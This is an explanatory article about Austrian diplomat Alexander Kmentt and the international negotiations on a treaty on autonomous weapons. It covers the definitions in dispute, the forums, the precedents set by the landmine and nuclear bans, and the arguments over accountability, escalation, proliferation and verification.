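# Alexander Kmentt and the diplomacy for a treaty on autonomous weapons

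## Who is Alexander Kmentt, and what are states negotiating about?

Alexander Kmentt is an Austrian diplomat who has spent most of his career on disarmament. He was one of the architects of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans nuclear weapons for the states that join it. Until late 2025 he directed the disarmament department of Austria's foreign ministry, where he led the Austrian effort to win binding international rules on autonomous weapons systems. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since December 2025 he has been Austria's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, where states hold most of their talks on these weapons.

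### A career in disarmament

Kmentt has a law degree from Graz and a master's in international relations from Cambridge. His first postings had little to do with weapons. UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to the Director-General* lists ministry jobs from 1994, six months at the embassy in Prague and three years as a cultural attaché in New York. From 2000 to 2004 he was Austria's deputy representative in Geneva to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum for negotiating arms control treaties. The Conference decides by consensus and has produced no treaty since the 1990s, so he had early experience of the kind of deadlock that now hampers the talks on autonomous weapons.

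He then spent about a year in Vienna as deputy director of the disarmament department and head of its nuclear unit, and chaired the European Union's working group on non-proliferation during Austria's 2006 presidency. From 2006 to 2011, he took leave from the ministry to work as special assistant to the head of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which monitors the world for nuclear explosions under a treaty that has yet to enter into force.

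He first served as director from 2011 to 2016. This term included the 2014 Vienna conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, a step towards the TPNW. From 2016 to 2019 he represented Austria on the EU's Political and Security Committee in Brussels, where member states' ambassadors prepare common foreign policy. He then wrote a book on the nuclear ban during a research stay at King's College London. UN Geneva dates the stay from 2019 to 2020, while the European Leadership Network's short biography, *Alexander Kmentt*, extends it to 2021. In 2021 he became director again and stayed until he left for Geneva.

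Career diplomats rotate through the directorship. Diplomatisches Magazin's *H.E. Dr. Alexander Marschik* shows that Marschik held it from 2007 to 2011 and then moved to the Brussels committee that Kmentt later joined. Kmentt's successor, George-Wilhelm Gallhofer, spoke as director at the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Austria, 2026).

The department's work is easiest to see in a written answer from Schallenberg (2023), then foreign minister, to members of parliament who had asked what had become of the ban on autonomous weapons. Ministry staff had written working papers for the Geneva talks and won the support of 70 states for a joint statement at the UN. They had also helped to negotiate a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which 83 states signed in Dublin in 2022. The head of the department had presided over the first meeting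 of the TPNW's parties.

The policy came from higher up. In February 2021 the National Council, the lower house of parliament, had passed a resolution whose title referred to a ban on autonomous weapons without human control, and Schallenberg told the members that his ministry had consistently represented that position. He did not set out what a director may decide alone, but it seems fairly clear that the minister answers to parliament for the policy, while the director and his staff draft texts, build coalitions and often chair meetings. A director therefore has a good deal of influence over tactics and wording but cannot commit Austria to a treaty. The ministry's authority is also limited. When asked how he had kept European Defence Fund money from going to autonomous weapons, Schallenberg replied that the fund was not his ministry's responsibility.

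### Which weapons count

States have argued about the definition for more than a decade. They do so in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. The December draft of the group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention, where "engage" means attack.

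Each verb adds a condition that a weapon must meet, so each can narrow the category. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, recorded that the chair had put "identify" back into the draft and then added a subparagraph to reassure states that feared a narrower scope. He had also replaced "user" with "operator" and removed a passage defining "lethal".

The group settled on a working version on 4 September 2026. Just before, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that he understood the words "is capable of" to govern everything that follows, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. On his reading, neither the designer's purpose nor the weapon's primary function matters. The group had considered wording of that kind and rejected it.

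One clear example of an autonomous weapon is a munition that a crew launches towards a stretch of enemy territory. It circles there for hours, compares its sensor readings with a stored profile of an air-defence radar, and dives on the first match. The crew chooses the area and the profile, but nobody chooses the specific radar it attacks.

A remotely piloted drone does not count as an autonomous weapon, because its pilot watches the video feed, decides what the object on the screen is, and fires. The aircraft may hold its own height and fly its own route, but that is autonomy in flying, not in attacking. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) drew the same contrast with drones and added that fully autonomous weapons have no human-operated "kill switch". The lack of a kill switch is a poor test, because on the chair's reading a weapon with an abort button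 still counts if it can finish the attack when nobody presses the button.

The hard cases lie in between. For example, a pilot might steer a drone towards a column of a dozen military vehicles before software takes over for the last stretch and picks which one to hit. In den Bosch distinguished a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that the personnel have themselves identified, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A weapon that picks from a class, such as any tank in a valley, falls within the definition, but one that only ever attacks specific groups, such as that column, seems to fall outside it.

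But the same drone, running the same software, may be able to carry out either order, and the test is what the system can do. Read strictly, the text would cover the drone even when its crew gives it only the first order. Not every government in the negotiations is likely to read it that way. The example is realistic. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* describes both sides in the war in Ukraine using AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack.

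Opinions on the wording differ. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the draft definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis of the adopted text on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

### What the law asks of an attacker

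International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, whatever weapon is used. Those who plan or carry out an attack may aim only at combatants and military objectives. They must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. They must also take feasible precautions, which include checking what the target is, choosing means that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. They may not attack people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

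With the radar-hunting munition, the commander has to make these judgements at launch, before anyone has found the radar, which may stand in an empty field or beside a clinic. Assessing civilian harm also means weighing lives against the value of the target, and that value can change within the hour. In a talk to Southeast Asian and partner governments in April 2026, Kmentt described the expert group's draft as an attempt to extend rules "which were written for humans" to autonomous warfare. A law blog published the talk as Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*.

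Hardly anyone at the talks denies that IHL covers these weapons. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that it does, and so does Russia. Governments disagree about whether the existing law is enough. In the automatic transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), the Russian delegate sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own form of human control. Austria's delegate answers, in effect, that a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law everyone claims to accept.

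### Geneva, where one state can block

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. The convention is a short framework with separate protocols, each restricting a kind of weapon, such as landmines or blinding lasers. A binding rule on autonomous weapons would be added as another protocol.

The treaty's parties adopted a mandate on the subject in 2013, held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the group's members are government delegations. The Red Cross, campaigners and academics also contribute. The group can only make recommendations to the treaty's parties.

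Its latest mandate, from 2023, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant states were to draft the contents of a possible agreement while leaving open whether it would be legally binding. They had 30 days of formal meetings over three years. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the last ten as 2 to 6 March and 31 August to 4 September 2026.

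The negotiations run by consensus. A text passes without a vote if no delegation objects, so a single government can stop it. Drafters also take out in advance whatever might provoke an objection. On the last day of the 2026 session, In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and called the delegates back at half past seven in the evening. They adopted the report that night. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through late changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed.

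States can also join a consensus with opposite intentions. Turkey said in a single statement that it would accept the report and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Austria wanted to use the same report as the basis for negotiating one. At their Review Conference in November 2026, the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

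Still, the rule has a serious argument in its favor. A text that military powers such as Russia, China and the United Kingdom have accepted line by line may achieve more than a stricter one they ignore, and all three welcomed the September report. The British delegate called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject.

### New York, where states vote

In the UN General Assembly, every member state has one vote and none has a veto. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to its First Committee and then to the full Assembly. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for the latest one, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Under the Geneva rule, any one of the six opponents in 2025 that was a party to the CCW could have blocked the text.

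However, such resolutions do not bind states, so a government that voted yes in 2025 took on no legal duty to change its arsenal. The Assembly can ask the Secretary-General for a report or convene consultations, and a majority can open treaty negotiations, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Any resulting treaty would still bind only the states that joined it.

Kmentt defended the use of both places in his April 2026 talk. He said the CCW lacks members, particularly in the region he was addressing, while cheap autonomous weapons will spread everywhere. In his view, bringing in the Assembly would "democratize" the discussion and make room for subjects that the expert group, which focuses on IHL, leaves aside: proliferation, human rights law, international criminal law and the risk to peace and security. Russia regards talks outside the CCW as counterproductive. The talks have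 nevertheless expanded from Geneva to New York, a change that *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) dates to 2025.

### Why a neutral state takes this on

Austria has been neutral since 1955. It belongs to the EU but not to NATO, and it is not a major military power. In a 2024 essay for an Austrian political science journal, *Disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation as an example*, Kmentt explained why such a country should work on disarmament. He was still director when he wrote it, but according to a footnote, the views are his own and not necessarily the ministry's.

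Kmentt starts from the view that neutrality restricts only what Austria can do militarily. In diplomacy, international law and conflict prevention, Austria is limited only by its ambition and priorities. He distinguishes disarmament from pacifism, writing that disarmament is security policy in Austria's interests because a small state is safer where law constrains the strong. Such work also helps answer the charge, which Austrians often hear, that they free-ride on other people's defence.

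Kmentt says neutrality gives Austria a niche in which it can contribute something of its own, as it did in the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions and then nuclear weapons. He also says it gives Austria more room to press for new law than NATO allies have, since they must coordinate their positions with others, above all the United States. He is more cautious about this on autonomous weapons, saying Austria "perhaps" has more latitude than EU members that are tied to NATO's internal deliberations.

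The caution is justified, because NATO members can also take a leading part. Belgium, a founding member, was among the countries that tabled the first General Assembly resolution on these weapons with Austria in 2023. Kmentt also uses the essay to plead for more resources, from which his own field stood to gain. He notes that the defence ministry's budget had risen sharply after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, an increase explicitly justified by the new security situation, and that he saw no comparable rise coming for the foreign ministry.

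## What did he take from the nuclear weapons ban?

Kmentt and his allies won the nuclear ban with a method diplomats call humanitarian disarmament, which Austria had helped develop twenty years earlier in the campaign against landmines. Its supporters argue for banning or restricting a weapon because of the harm it does to people, and they accept a strong rule even if the major military powers stay out. Kmentt describes the method in his 2021 book on the nuclear treaty and, more briefly, in his essay on neutrality.

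### The landmine precedent

Armies long regarded anti-personnel mines as ordinary weapons that protected borders and positions. In 1980 a protocol to the CCW restricted them, and when the parties revised it in the mid-1990s they still did not ban them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate outside the UN. Only states that supported this goal had full voting rights, and if they could not agree, a two-thirds majority could decide. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States came and tried to weaken the text. After fourteen months, states signed the mine ban treaty in Ottawa in December 1997.

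Kmentt credits the success of the campaign against mines mainly to a change of argument. The campaign weighed the military usefulness of mines directly against the suffering they cause for decades afterwards, and he thinks the military case could hardly be defended once the two were compared. Some of the evidence came from the Red Cross, which published figures from its field hospitals. In the neutrality essay, he describes the coalition as like-minded states from all parts of the world, working with the Red Cross and many campaign groups.

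He also says that these states preferred a strong, clear ban to a weaker norm that more countries would have accepted. Universal membership requires a text that the heaviest users of a weapon can sign, so they get to write the exceptions. A clear ban may bind fewer states at first, but it stigmatizes the weapon, and that can affect governments that never joined. This seems to have worked with landmines. The trade in them almost stopped, and some states outside the treaty changed their behaviour too.

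Norway repeated the approach with cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area and leave many unexploded. When the CCW's member states failed to agree on them in 2006, only 25 states had backed a declaration calling for stronger action. Norway invited governments to Oslo anyway, and they agreed on a ban two years later.

Both treaties are now under strain. Docherty (2025), speaking to the First Committee for nearly 100 campaign groups, said humanitarian disarmament was under attack on several fronts and pointed to the continuing use of landmines and cluster munitions. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty. This counts against the argument about strong norms, because these countries had accepted the ban and dropped it when they felt threatened. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament*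 (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, is a guide to keeping such campaigns going in "challenging times".

### From Oslo to Vienna

The nuclear campaign grew out of disappointment with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, most countries renounce nuclear weapons, and the five that are allowed to have them promise to pursue disarmament. In 2010 its members agreed on an action plan and, for the first time, expressed concern about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war. Kmentt recalled at his book launch that the agreement raised hopes among states without nuclear weapons, and that the lack of progress afterwards pushed them to try something else. The Vienna research centre VCDNP reported his remarks in its account of the launch, *The Treaty Prohibiting Nuclear Weapons* (2021).

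The Red Cross had pressed for the new wording in 2010. A year later it warned that nobody had a plan or the ability to respond adequately to even a limited use of nuclear weapons, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Der Atomwaffenverbotsvertrag (AVV) wird zur Unterzeichnung aufgelegt*. The ICRC's *Let us move towards world without nuclear weapons* credits a resolution the Red Cross movement passed that year with helping to recast the issue in human terms.

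A small group of governments then arranged international conferences in Oslo in 2013, the Mexican state of Nayarit in February 2014, and Vienna that December. The conferences focused on what would happen to people if a weapon went off, whereas nuclear diplomacy usually deals with warhead numbers and the balance between rivals. Scientists presented work on climate and harvests, including evidence that even a regional nuclear war could threaten the food supply of billions. Other sessions covered occasions when governments had come close to using the weapons. Survivors of the bombings and of nuclear tests also spoke.

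A government can believe in deterrence and still have no answer to the evidence on medical help. *Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear events* (Malich, Coupland and colleagues, 2015) described a specialist unit that the Red Cross had built to respond to such events, or at least to small ones. It put the chances of bringing effective help after large-scale use at "near to zero". The evidence of humanitarian harm also gives countries far from any nuclear rivalry a reason to take part, since smoke and crop failures would reach them too. Kmentt said at the launch that the approach had appealed to states that had rarely been active on nuclear questions.

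Kmentt organised the Vienna conference. The United States and the United Kingdom attended, after staying away from the earlier conferences in Oslo and Nayarit. At the end, Austria issued a pledge that Kmentt had drafted. It did so in its own name, so no other delegation could block it. The pledge called for measures to fill the "legal gap" on nuclear weapons but did not mention a treaty, which probably made it easier for cautious governments to sign up later.

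Other states began to endorse Austria's pledge, which became the Humanitarian Pledge, and by the European Leadership Network's count 135 states formally supported it. Kmentt gives much of the credit to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of campaign groups. He writes in his book that ICAN turned the pledge into the campaign tool his ministry had hoped for. The passage appears in IPPNW's *The back story of the ban treaty* (2022), a sympathetic review by the physicians' organisation that launched ICAN in 2007.

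### From a pledge to a treaty

The conferences were officially about evidence, but the nuclear-armed states suspected from the start that the real aim was a ban. According to IPPNW, the campaigners knew this suspicion was right. Many of the governments involved were less sure. Kmentt writes that diplomats saw a ban treaty as an "attractive but unlikely, disruptive idea", and a politically risky one. He had to hold together a group in which some members wanted to move much faster than others.

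He thinks the nuclear powers helped him without meaning to. At the VCDNP launch, he argued that their early refusal even to discuss humanitarian consequences had added energy to the movement and mobilised more of the other states.

Two UN working groups, in 2013 and 2016, examined the legal options. The second recommended negotiations on a ban, the General Assembly agreed, and states wrote the treaty in 2017. Kmentt considers it important that the Assembly's rules allow voting. When a majority can outvote it, a delegation that dislikes a paragraph has to bargain over it, which makes agreement without a vote more likely. Strict consensus rewards refusal and creates what he calls a "veto-mindset". The treaty did go to a vote, with 122 states in favour, the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. This is a limited test of his theory, though, because the nuclear-armed states, which had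 the most to lose, boycotted the talks and so did not bargain.

Those who came still disagreed, including over whether to ban threatening to use nuclear weapons as well as using them. A ban on threats would outlaw deterrence itself, but it stayed in the treaty.

The treaty entered into force in January 2021, and in June 2022 Kmentt presided over the first meeting of its parties, in Vienna. Russia had invaded Ukraine four months earlier and was making nuclear threats. The parties condemned all nuclear threats without naming Russia and adopted an action plan. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands, all NATO members, sent observers.

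### A ban without the nuclear powers

The main criticism of the nuclear weapons ban is that none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. The allies that rely on American nuclear weapons for protection have stayed out too. The parties had no nuclear weapons, so the ban has not removed any warheads. When it opened for signature in 2017, critics were already calling it a "shotgun treaty", "ineffective" and "counterproductive". Berger, an arms control researcher, collected these verdicts alongside much warmer ones.

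Kmentt's best-known reply is to the charge that the treaty divides the world. The nuclear powers say they dislike it because it is divisive, he writes, "but it is only divisive because they do not like it". The reply is well put, but it only deals with who is to blame for the split, not with whether the treaty makes anyone safer.

He also argues in the book that the boycott made it important to set out how nuclear-armed states could join later, and that the negotiators were prudent not to prescribe every step of their disarmament. IPPNW attributes to him and a fellow campaigner the view that the norms came out clearer because opponents could not weaken them. Even without nuclear-armed members, he says, the treaty has meant that since 2017 nobody can pretend that most states regard threats of mass devastation as legal or legitimate. Elizabeth Minor of the campaign group Article 36 had already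 argued in the ICRC's *Towards a humanitarian ban on nuclear weapons* (2016) that a ban could have practical effects whether or not nuclear-armed states took part at first.

The treaty has wide support. Snyder (2026) reports in *After five years, what impact has the nuclear ban treaty had* that a majority of eligible states have signed, ratified or acceded to it. Kmentt wrote in 2024 that two thirds of UN members supported it. Kmentt's higher figure presumably includes governments that back the treaty in UN votes but have not joined it.

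In the neutrality essay, Kmentt admits that the nuclear-armed states and their allies are moving back towards deterrence, and that reversing this will take a long effort to change the debate, "if it is possible at all". This makes his defence of the treaty hard to test. If success means a slow change in how people think about deterrence, supporters could say the treaty was working even if it didn't affect a single arsenal for decades. The landmine ban is better evidence for the method, because one can count the mines and the victims.

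### Does the method carry over?

Kmentt's essay moves from the nuclear ban to autonomous weapons in a single paragraph, where he draws one direct parallel: neutrality may again give Austria more room to act. International Relations Review's *Austria in the 21st Century Oppenheimer Moment* goes further, describing Austria as using "similar strategies" on both. The two efforts do resemble each other. Austria again held a large conference in Vienna, in 2024, gathered states from several regions and turned to the General Assembly. Campaigners also saw the two causes as related. Human Rights Watch's *Growing international movement against killer robots* (2017) presented them side by side as humanitarian efforts, but it described nuclear weapons as the gravest existing danger and autonomous weapons as the "number one future threat".

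The comparison with nuclear weapons is less encouraging if taken further than Kmentt takes it. The nuclear campaign could point to the victims of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear tests. Autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury. A person killed by a drone that chose its own target has the same wounds as someone killed by a piloted drone, and an investigator may not be able to tell from the wreckage which kind of drone it was. Doctors can therefore attribute few casualties to autonomous weapons, although weapons with growing autonomy are now in use in Ukraine.

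Governments have rarely banned a weapon before seeing what it does. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* points out that the nuclear treaty took effect 75 years after Hiroshima, and names the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as the major exception. The CCW adopted that protocol by consensus before any army had fielded the weapon widely, which is an encouraging precedent. The United States opposed the ban at first but later supported it, and the final text covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. However, armies saw little use for blinding lasers, whereas they badly want autonomy. A drone that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams the signal, and one operator can launch many of them.

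This also weakens the landmine campaign's central argument, which weighed military use against human suffering. Supporters of autonomous weapons say that better sensors and software could reduce civilian deaths. If they are right, the humanitarian argument starts to favour the weapons. The German political scientists Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, identify this as the weak point in the campaign against autonomous weapons. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions had argued successfully that those weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants. Using the same argument against autonomous weapons implies that a machine that can tell the difference is acceptable. Rosert and Sauer would instead put human dignity first and argue that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. This seems right as far as it goes, and better software cannot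 refute it, but governments would have to act on a principle, without the hospital figures that persuaded them about mines.

More countries can also get autonomous weapons than nuclear weapons. This contrast is partly Kmentt's own, since he has warned about the spread of cheap autonomous weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Nearly all the countries that joined the nuclear ban had already renounced them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they gave up little military capability by joining. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would give up more, because many of them could build or buy such weapons, and some have neighbours who will. The treaty could therefore change what its own members do from the first day, which the nuclear ban could not. But a government near a hostile neighbour would have more reason to stay out, or to leave later, as the five countries on Russia's border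 did with the landmine treaty.

Kmentt's preference for a strong, clear norm is hardest to apply when deciding what a treaty on autonomous weapons should ban or require. The nuclear treaty bans one kind of object completely. Most proposals on autonomous weapons, including Austria's, would ban some systems and regulate the others, requiring human control. Autonomy is also harder to stigmatise than landmines, which are easy to recognise, because a software update can add it to an ordinary drone. A treaty could still be strong, but its strength would depend on how precisely it defines human control, and governments disagree on that definition.

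Even for those who prefer strong norms, a weak first agreement may be less of a failure than it seems. Project Ploughshares examined six treaties, including the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and found that less restrictive or less detailed agreements had preceded each one. The 1980 protocol on mines looked like a failure for years, but its shortcomings later helped persuade governments that only a ban would be enough. They took seventeen years to agree on one, which would be a long time for a technology that changes as quickly as autonomous weapons.

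## Why does he want a binding treaty?

Kmentt has argued for a treaty mostly in interviews and short talks. He makes the argument most fully in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the January/February 2025 issue of the American magazine *Arms Control Today*. He was still director when he wrote it, but it carries a note that the views are his own and not necessarily the government's.

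The best-known phrase in the Austrian campaign came from Kmentt's minister, Alexander Schallenberg, who told a conference in Vienna on 29 April 2024 that "This is the Oppenheimer Moment of our generation", as Tirone reported in *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes* (2024). J. Robert Oppenheimer helped build the atomic bomb and later called for controls on nuclear weapons. Schallenberg meant that governments had little time to agree on rules that keep humans in control, according to The Decoder's *Experts call for swift action against autonomous weapons in "Oppenheimer moment"*. Austria repeated the phrase more cautiously in a submission to the UN that year, saying that this "could be" such a moment.

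In his article, Kmentt attributes the phrase to others and draws a gloomier lesson from it. He writes that the scientists of the Manhattan Project asked for regulation after 1945, but governments caught up in the Cold War ignored them, and a long nuclear arms race followed.

### What the treaty would ban

Kmentt's article backs the approach Austria set out in its 2024 submission, which contains two prohibitions. One covers weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control. The other covers weapons that select and attack people in ways that violate human dignity, the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience.

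States could keep all other autonomous weapons, but only under "meaningful human control". Under Austria's conditions for this control, users must understand how the weapon works and assess the place where they intend to use it. They must then limit how long it operates, over what area, how many attacks it makes and against which types of target, as the situation requires. States would also have to keep reviewing a weapon as it changes, including any data its software learns from.

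Austria's proposal would seem to allow a munition to circle over enemy territory looking for an air-defence radar if the crew knows its sensor well, has checked that the area is almost empty desert, and has set the weapon to search for two hours and attack only radars. The soldiers operating the radar may die, but the weapon selects the radar, not them. If there were a town in the area, the crew would have to shorten the search, move it or give it up.

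If the manufacturer replaced the fixed radar profile with software that kept learning in flight, the crew could no longer predict what the munition would attack, and the first prohibition would apply. If the army instead loaded a profile of people carrying rifles, the second might apply. This is uncertain because Austria's wording bans attacks on people only "in a manner" that violates their dignity and does not say whether any other manner exists. A ban on any use against human targets would be simpler, and it was discussed at an April 2024 webinar where Kmentt was one of three speakers, according to VCDNP's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2024). In his article, Kmentt complains that the expert group's draft does not deal effectively with weapons aimed at people.

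### Machines deciding to kill

In interviews, Kmentt tends to put the ethical argument first. Modern Diplomacy's *A.I.-controlled killer drones become reality* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times article from that November, quotes him as saying that the role of humans in the use of force is a fundamental question of security, law and ethics. In December, The Nation (2023) quoted him as saying that humanity was about to cross "a major threshold" because algorithms would make life-and-death decisions.

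In the 2025 article, Kmentt argues that attacking people automatically risks depriving them of their dignity and makes the use of force less human. He also worries that armies might neglect protections that are inconvenient to automate, such as the rule against attacking wounded soldiers. He fears too that software that sorts people by demographic group may have absorbed society's prejudices from its data, so that its mistakes fall most heavily on people who are already marginalised.

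The obvious reply is that the machines may do better than soldiers. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, supports regulation but sets out this argument fairly. A machine feels no fear or fatigue, does not take revenge, and can wait before returning fire because it has no instinct to protect itself. Ford (2020), then the US assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, pointed out in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* that human judgement is biased too. He said that whether machines make worse decisions is an empirical question that testing could answer. In May 2025 a Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters that autonomous weapons might endanger civilians less than conventional ones (KSL, *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*). Scientific American also reports the argument that AI-assisted weapons could help vulnerable countries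 defend themselves.

Kmentt does not really answer the point about accuracy. He mentions a "potentially flawed confidence in technological solutions" but cites no evidence either way. He argues instead that the military advantage of weapons beyond human control is "unclear at best", and that military interests have had more than ten years to influence the rules under discussion.

This is persuasive for the weapons that a treaty would ban, since few commanders would want one whose behaviour they cannot predict, but less so for those it would restrict. Autonomous weapons resist jamming and need fewer operators, and Sauer points out that they also react faster than remotely operated ones. Limits on time, area and the number of attacks would reduce some of these benefits. Kmentt does not say how much a government would give up, which one that expects autonomy to save its soldiers' lives will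 want to know.

### Who is responsible for the attack

International humanitarian law assumes that someone makes a judgement and can answer for it. Kmentt argues that this assumption fails when the people responsible for a weapon do not fully understand it and so cannot predict what it will do. He also expects police and border guards to use autonomous weapons. Human rights law applies to that use, and rules adequate for the battlefield may not satisfy it.

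American officials have replied that existing law is enough, and the Pentagon said in 2025 that nobody had convinced it otherwise. Ford argued that IHL applies to every weapon and that people and states remain responsible for how they use weapons. The United States also reviews new weapons before deploying them, considering the intended environment, tactics and rules of engagement. Ford knew of no persuasive evidence that such reviews could not handle autonomy.

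Ford's view of control partly overlaps with Austria's. He thought the judgement people exercise while developing and deploying a weapon may matter more than their control over it at any given moment, and most of Austria's conditions also concern what people do before launch. They differ over who should set the standard. Ford would leave it to national reviews, but he also urged Russia and China to improve theirs, which suggests that a national review protects civilians only as well as the country conducting it wants it to. Kmentt argues that common rules would give commanders and companies clear direction. Austria says in its submission that existing law applies in full but is not developed enough to deal with these weapons.

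Another critic, Castellanos-Jankiewicz, wants a binding treaty but thinks that the expert group's rules on human control would leave an enforcement gap (*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, 2026). His main example is a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Forensic analysis showed that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

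Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once such a drone is out of contact, only the decisions made before launch matter for liability. The operators chose a category of target and never saw the particular tank. Criminal law generally requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a prosecutor would struggle to convict a commander whose weapon killed in a way he did not foresee. Investigators may not be able to establish what the drone detected. The expert group's report also assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these systems, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz would make them liable.

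Kmentt is more confident in the group's text, which he said in his April 2026 talk "safeguards accountability and responsibility" by linking the effects of force to human agency. Austria's own proposal partly closes the gap by requiring those who authorise an attack to be able to explain and predict its foreseeable effects. Launching a weapon without that ability would presumably be a breach in itself, whatever happened afterwards. That would help to hold a state responsible, but it would not establish the intent needed to convict a person. Kmentt does not propose liability for manufacturers in either his article or his talk, and Austria's submission treats industry as a partner that wants legal clarity.

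### Escalation and rivals who ignore the rules

Kmentt sees two ways autonomous weapons could start or widen a war. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may resort to force sooner. And when machines on both sides respond to each other at high speed, a clash can grow before people have time to stop it. Sauer thinks speed is arguably the main reason armies want autonomy, which would mean that this second danger comes from the feature they want most.

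Kmentt also fears an arms race in which mistrust leads each state to build what it expects its rivals to build. In the April 2026 talk, he said the biggest threat was a "race to the bottom", with states undermining existing law and ignoring the ethics behind it.

Austria's treaty might not do much about escalation. Limits on area and duration would keep some machines from encountering each other, but neither prohibition mentions speed, and a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles could stay in service. Kmentt acknowledges in his article that even complete success in the expert group would not address such risks.

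A harder objection, given the arms race, is that the worst offenders would not obey a treaty. Ford noted that Russia and Syria had used chemical weapons even though both belong to a treaty that bans them and has inspectors. He argued that scrupulous governments would comply with a ban on autonomous weapons while China and Russia would build them anyway. He thought a successful campaign might amount to "*de facto* disarmament" of the democracies.

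Kmentt hears this worry from Western governments that are otherwise frustrated by the lack of progress. He repeats that they would lose little, because the prohibitions cover weapons that cannot comply with IHL. He also argues that a state that refuses any rules until every rival accepts them is in effect accepting, for itself or its adversaries, weapons that it believes to be illegal. He calls waiting for unanimity "disingenuous", because few international questions produce it.

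The first reply creates a difficulty for Kmentt. If the treaty bans only what IHL already forbids, a law-abiding state gives up almost nothing by joining, but critics can ask what the treaty adds. If it goes further, for instance by banning weapons that target people, it adds a good deal, but a government facing Russia could reasonably ask what it would lose by joining. Kmentt's best answer is probably that a treaty would make the law clearer. States that agree on the principles can still disagree about whether a particular weapon meets them, and a treaty could settle some of those disagreements in advance. But clearer rules would not restrain a government that intends to break them.

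### Cheap weapons in many hands

In the April 2026 talk, Kmentt said the risk of these cheap weapons reaching armed groups was "maybe" unprecedented. His 2025 article suggests they could become a weapon of choice for terrorists.

The spread of remotely piloted drones offers some support for this. Sauer cites figures from the New America Foundation showing that 38 countries had armed drones by about 2021, as did Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and Islamic State. Autonomy could spread even faster because it is mostly software, which people can copy at almost no cost or steal over a network. Universities and technology companies develop much of it because it has many civilian uses.

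But the easier the weapons are to make, the less a treaty between states can do about them. A militant group with commercial drones and copied software does not need a government to supply it. Kmentt's article says only that controlling the spread will take coordinated legal, political and technical measures.

He was more sceptical in an interview during the Vienna conference in April 2024. "A classical approach to arms control doesn't work", he told Tirone, because the subject is a combination of technologies with both civilian and military uses rather than a single weapons system. Tirone understood him to mean that countries might have to make do with existing law, and reported that he pointed to export controls and humanitarian law. This seems at odds with the article published less than a year later, which insists that states must negotiate a treaty. Perhaps he was talking about the near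 term, or about treaties that limit the number of weapons, which Austria is not proposing.

The same feature of the technology makes a treaty hard to verify. Ford considered an international authority that would inspect the source code of every weapon and dismissed the idea as unworkable. Governments would not hand over the code for their most advanced weapons. If they did, they could alter it the day after the inspection. They could also keep a communications link for show and have a second computer, instead of a person, approve each attack.

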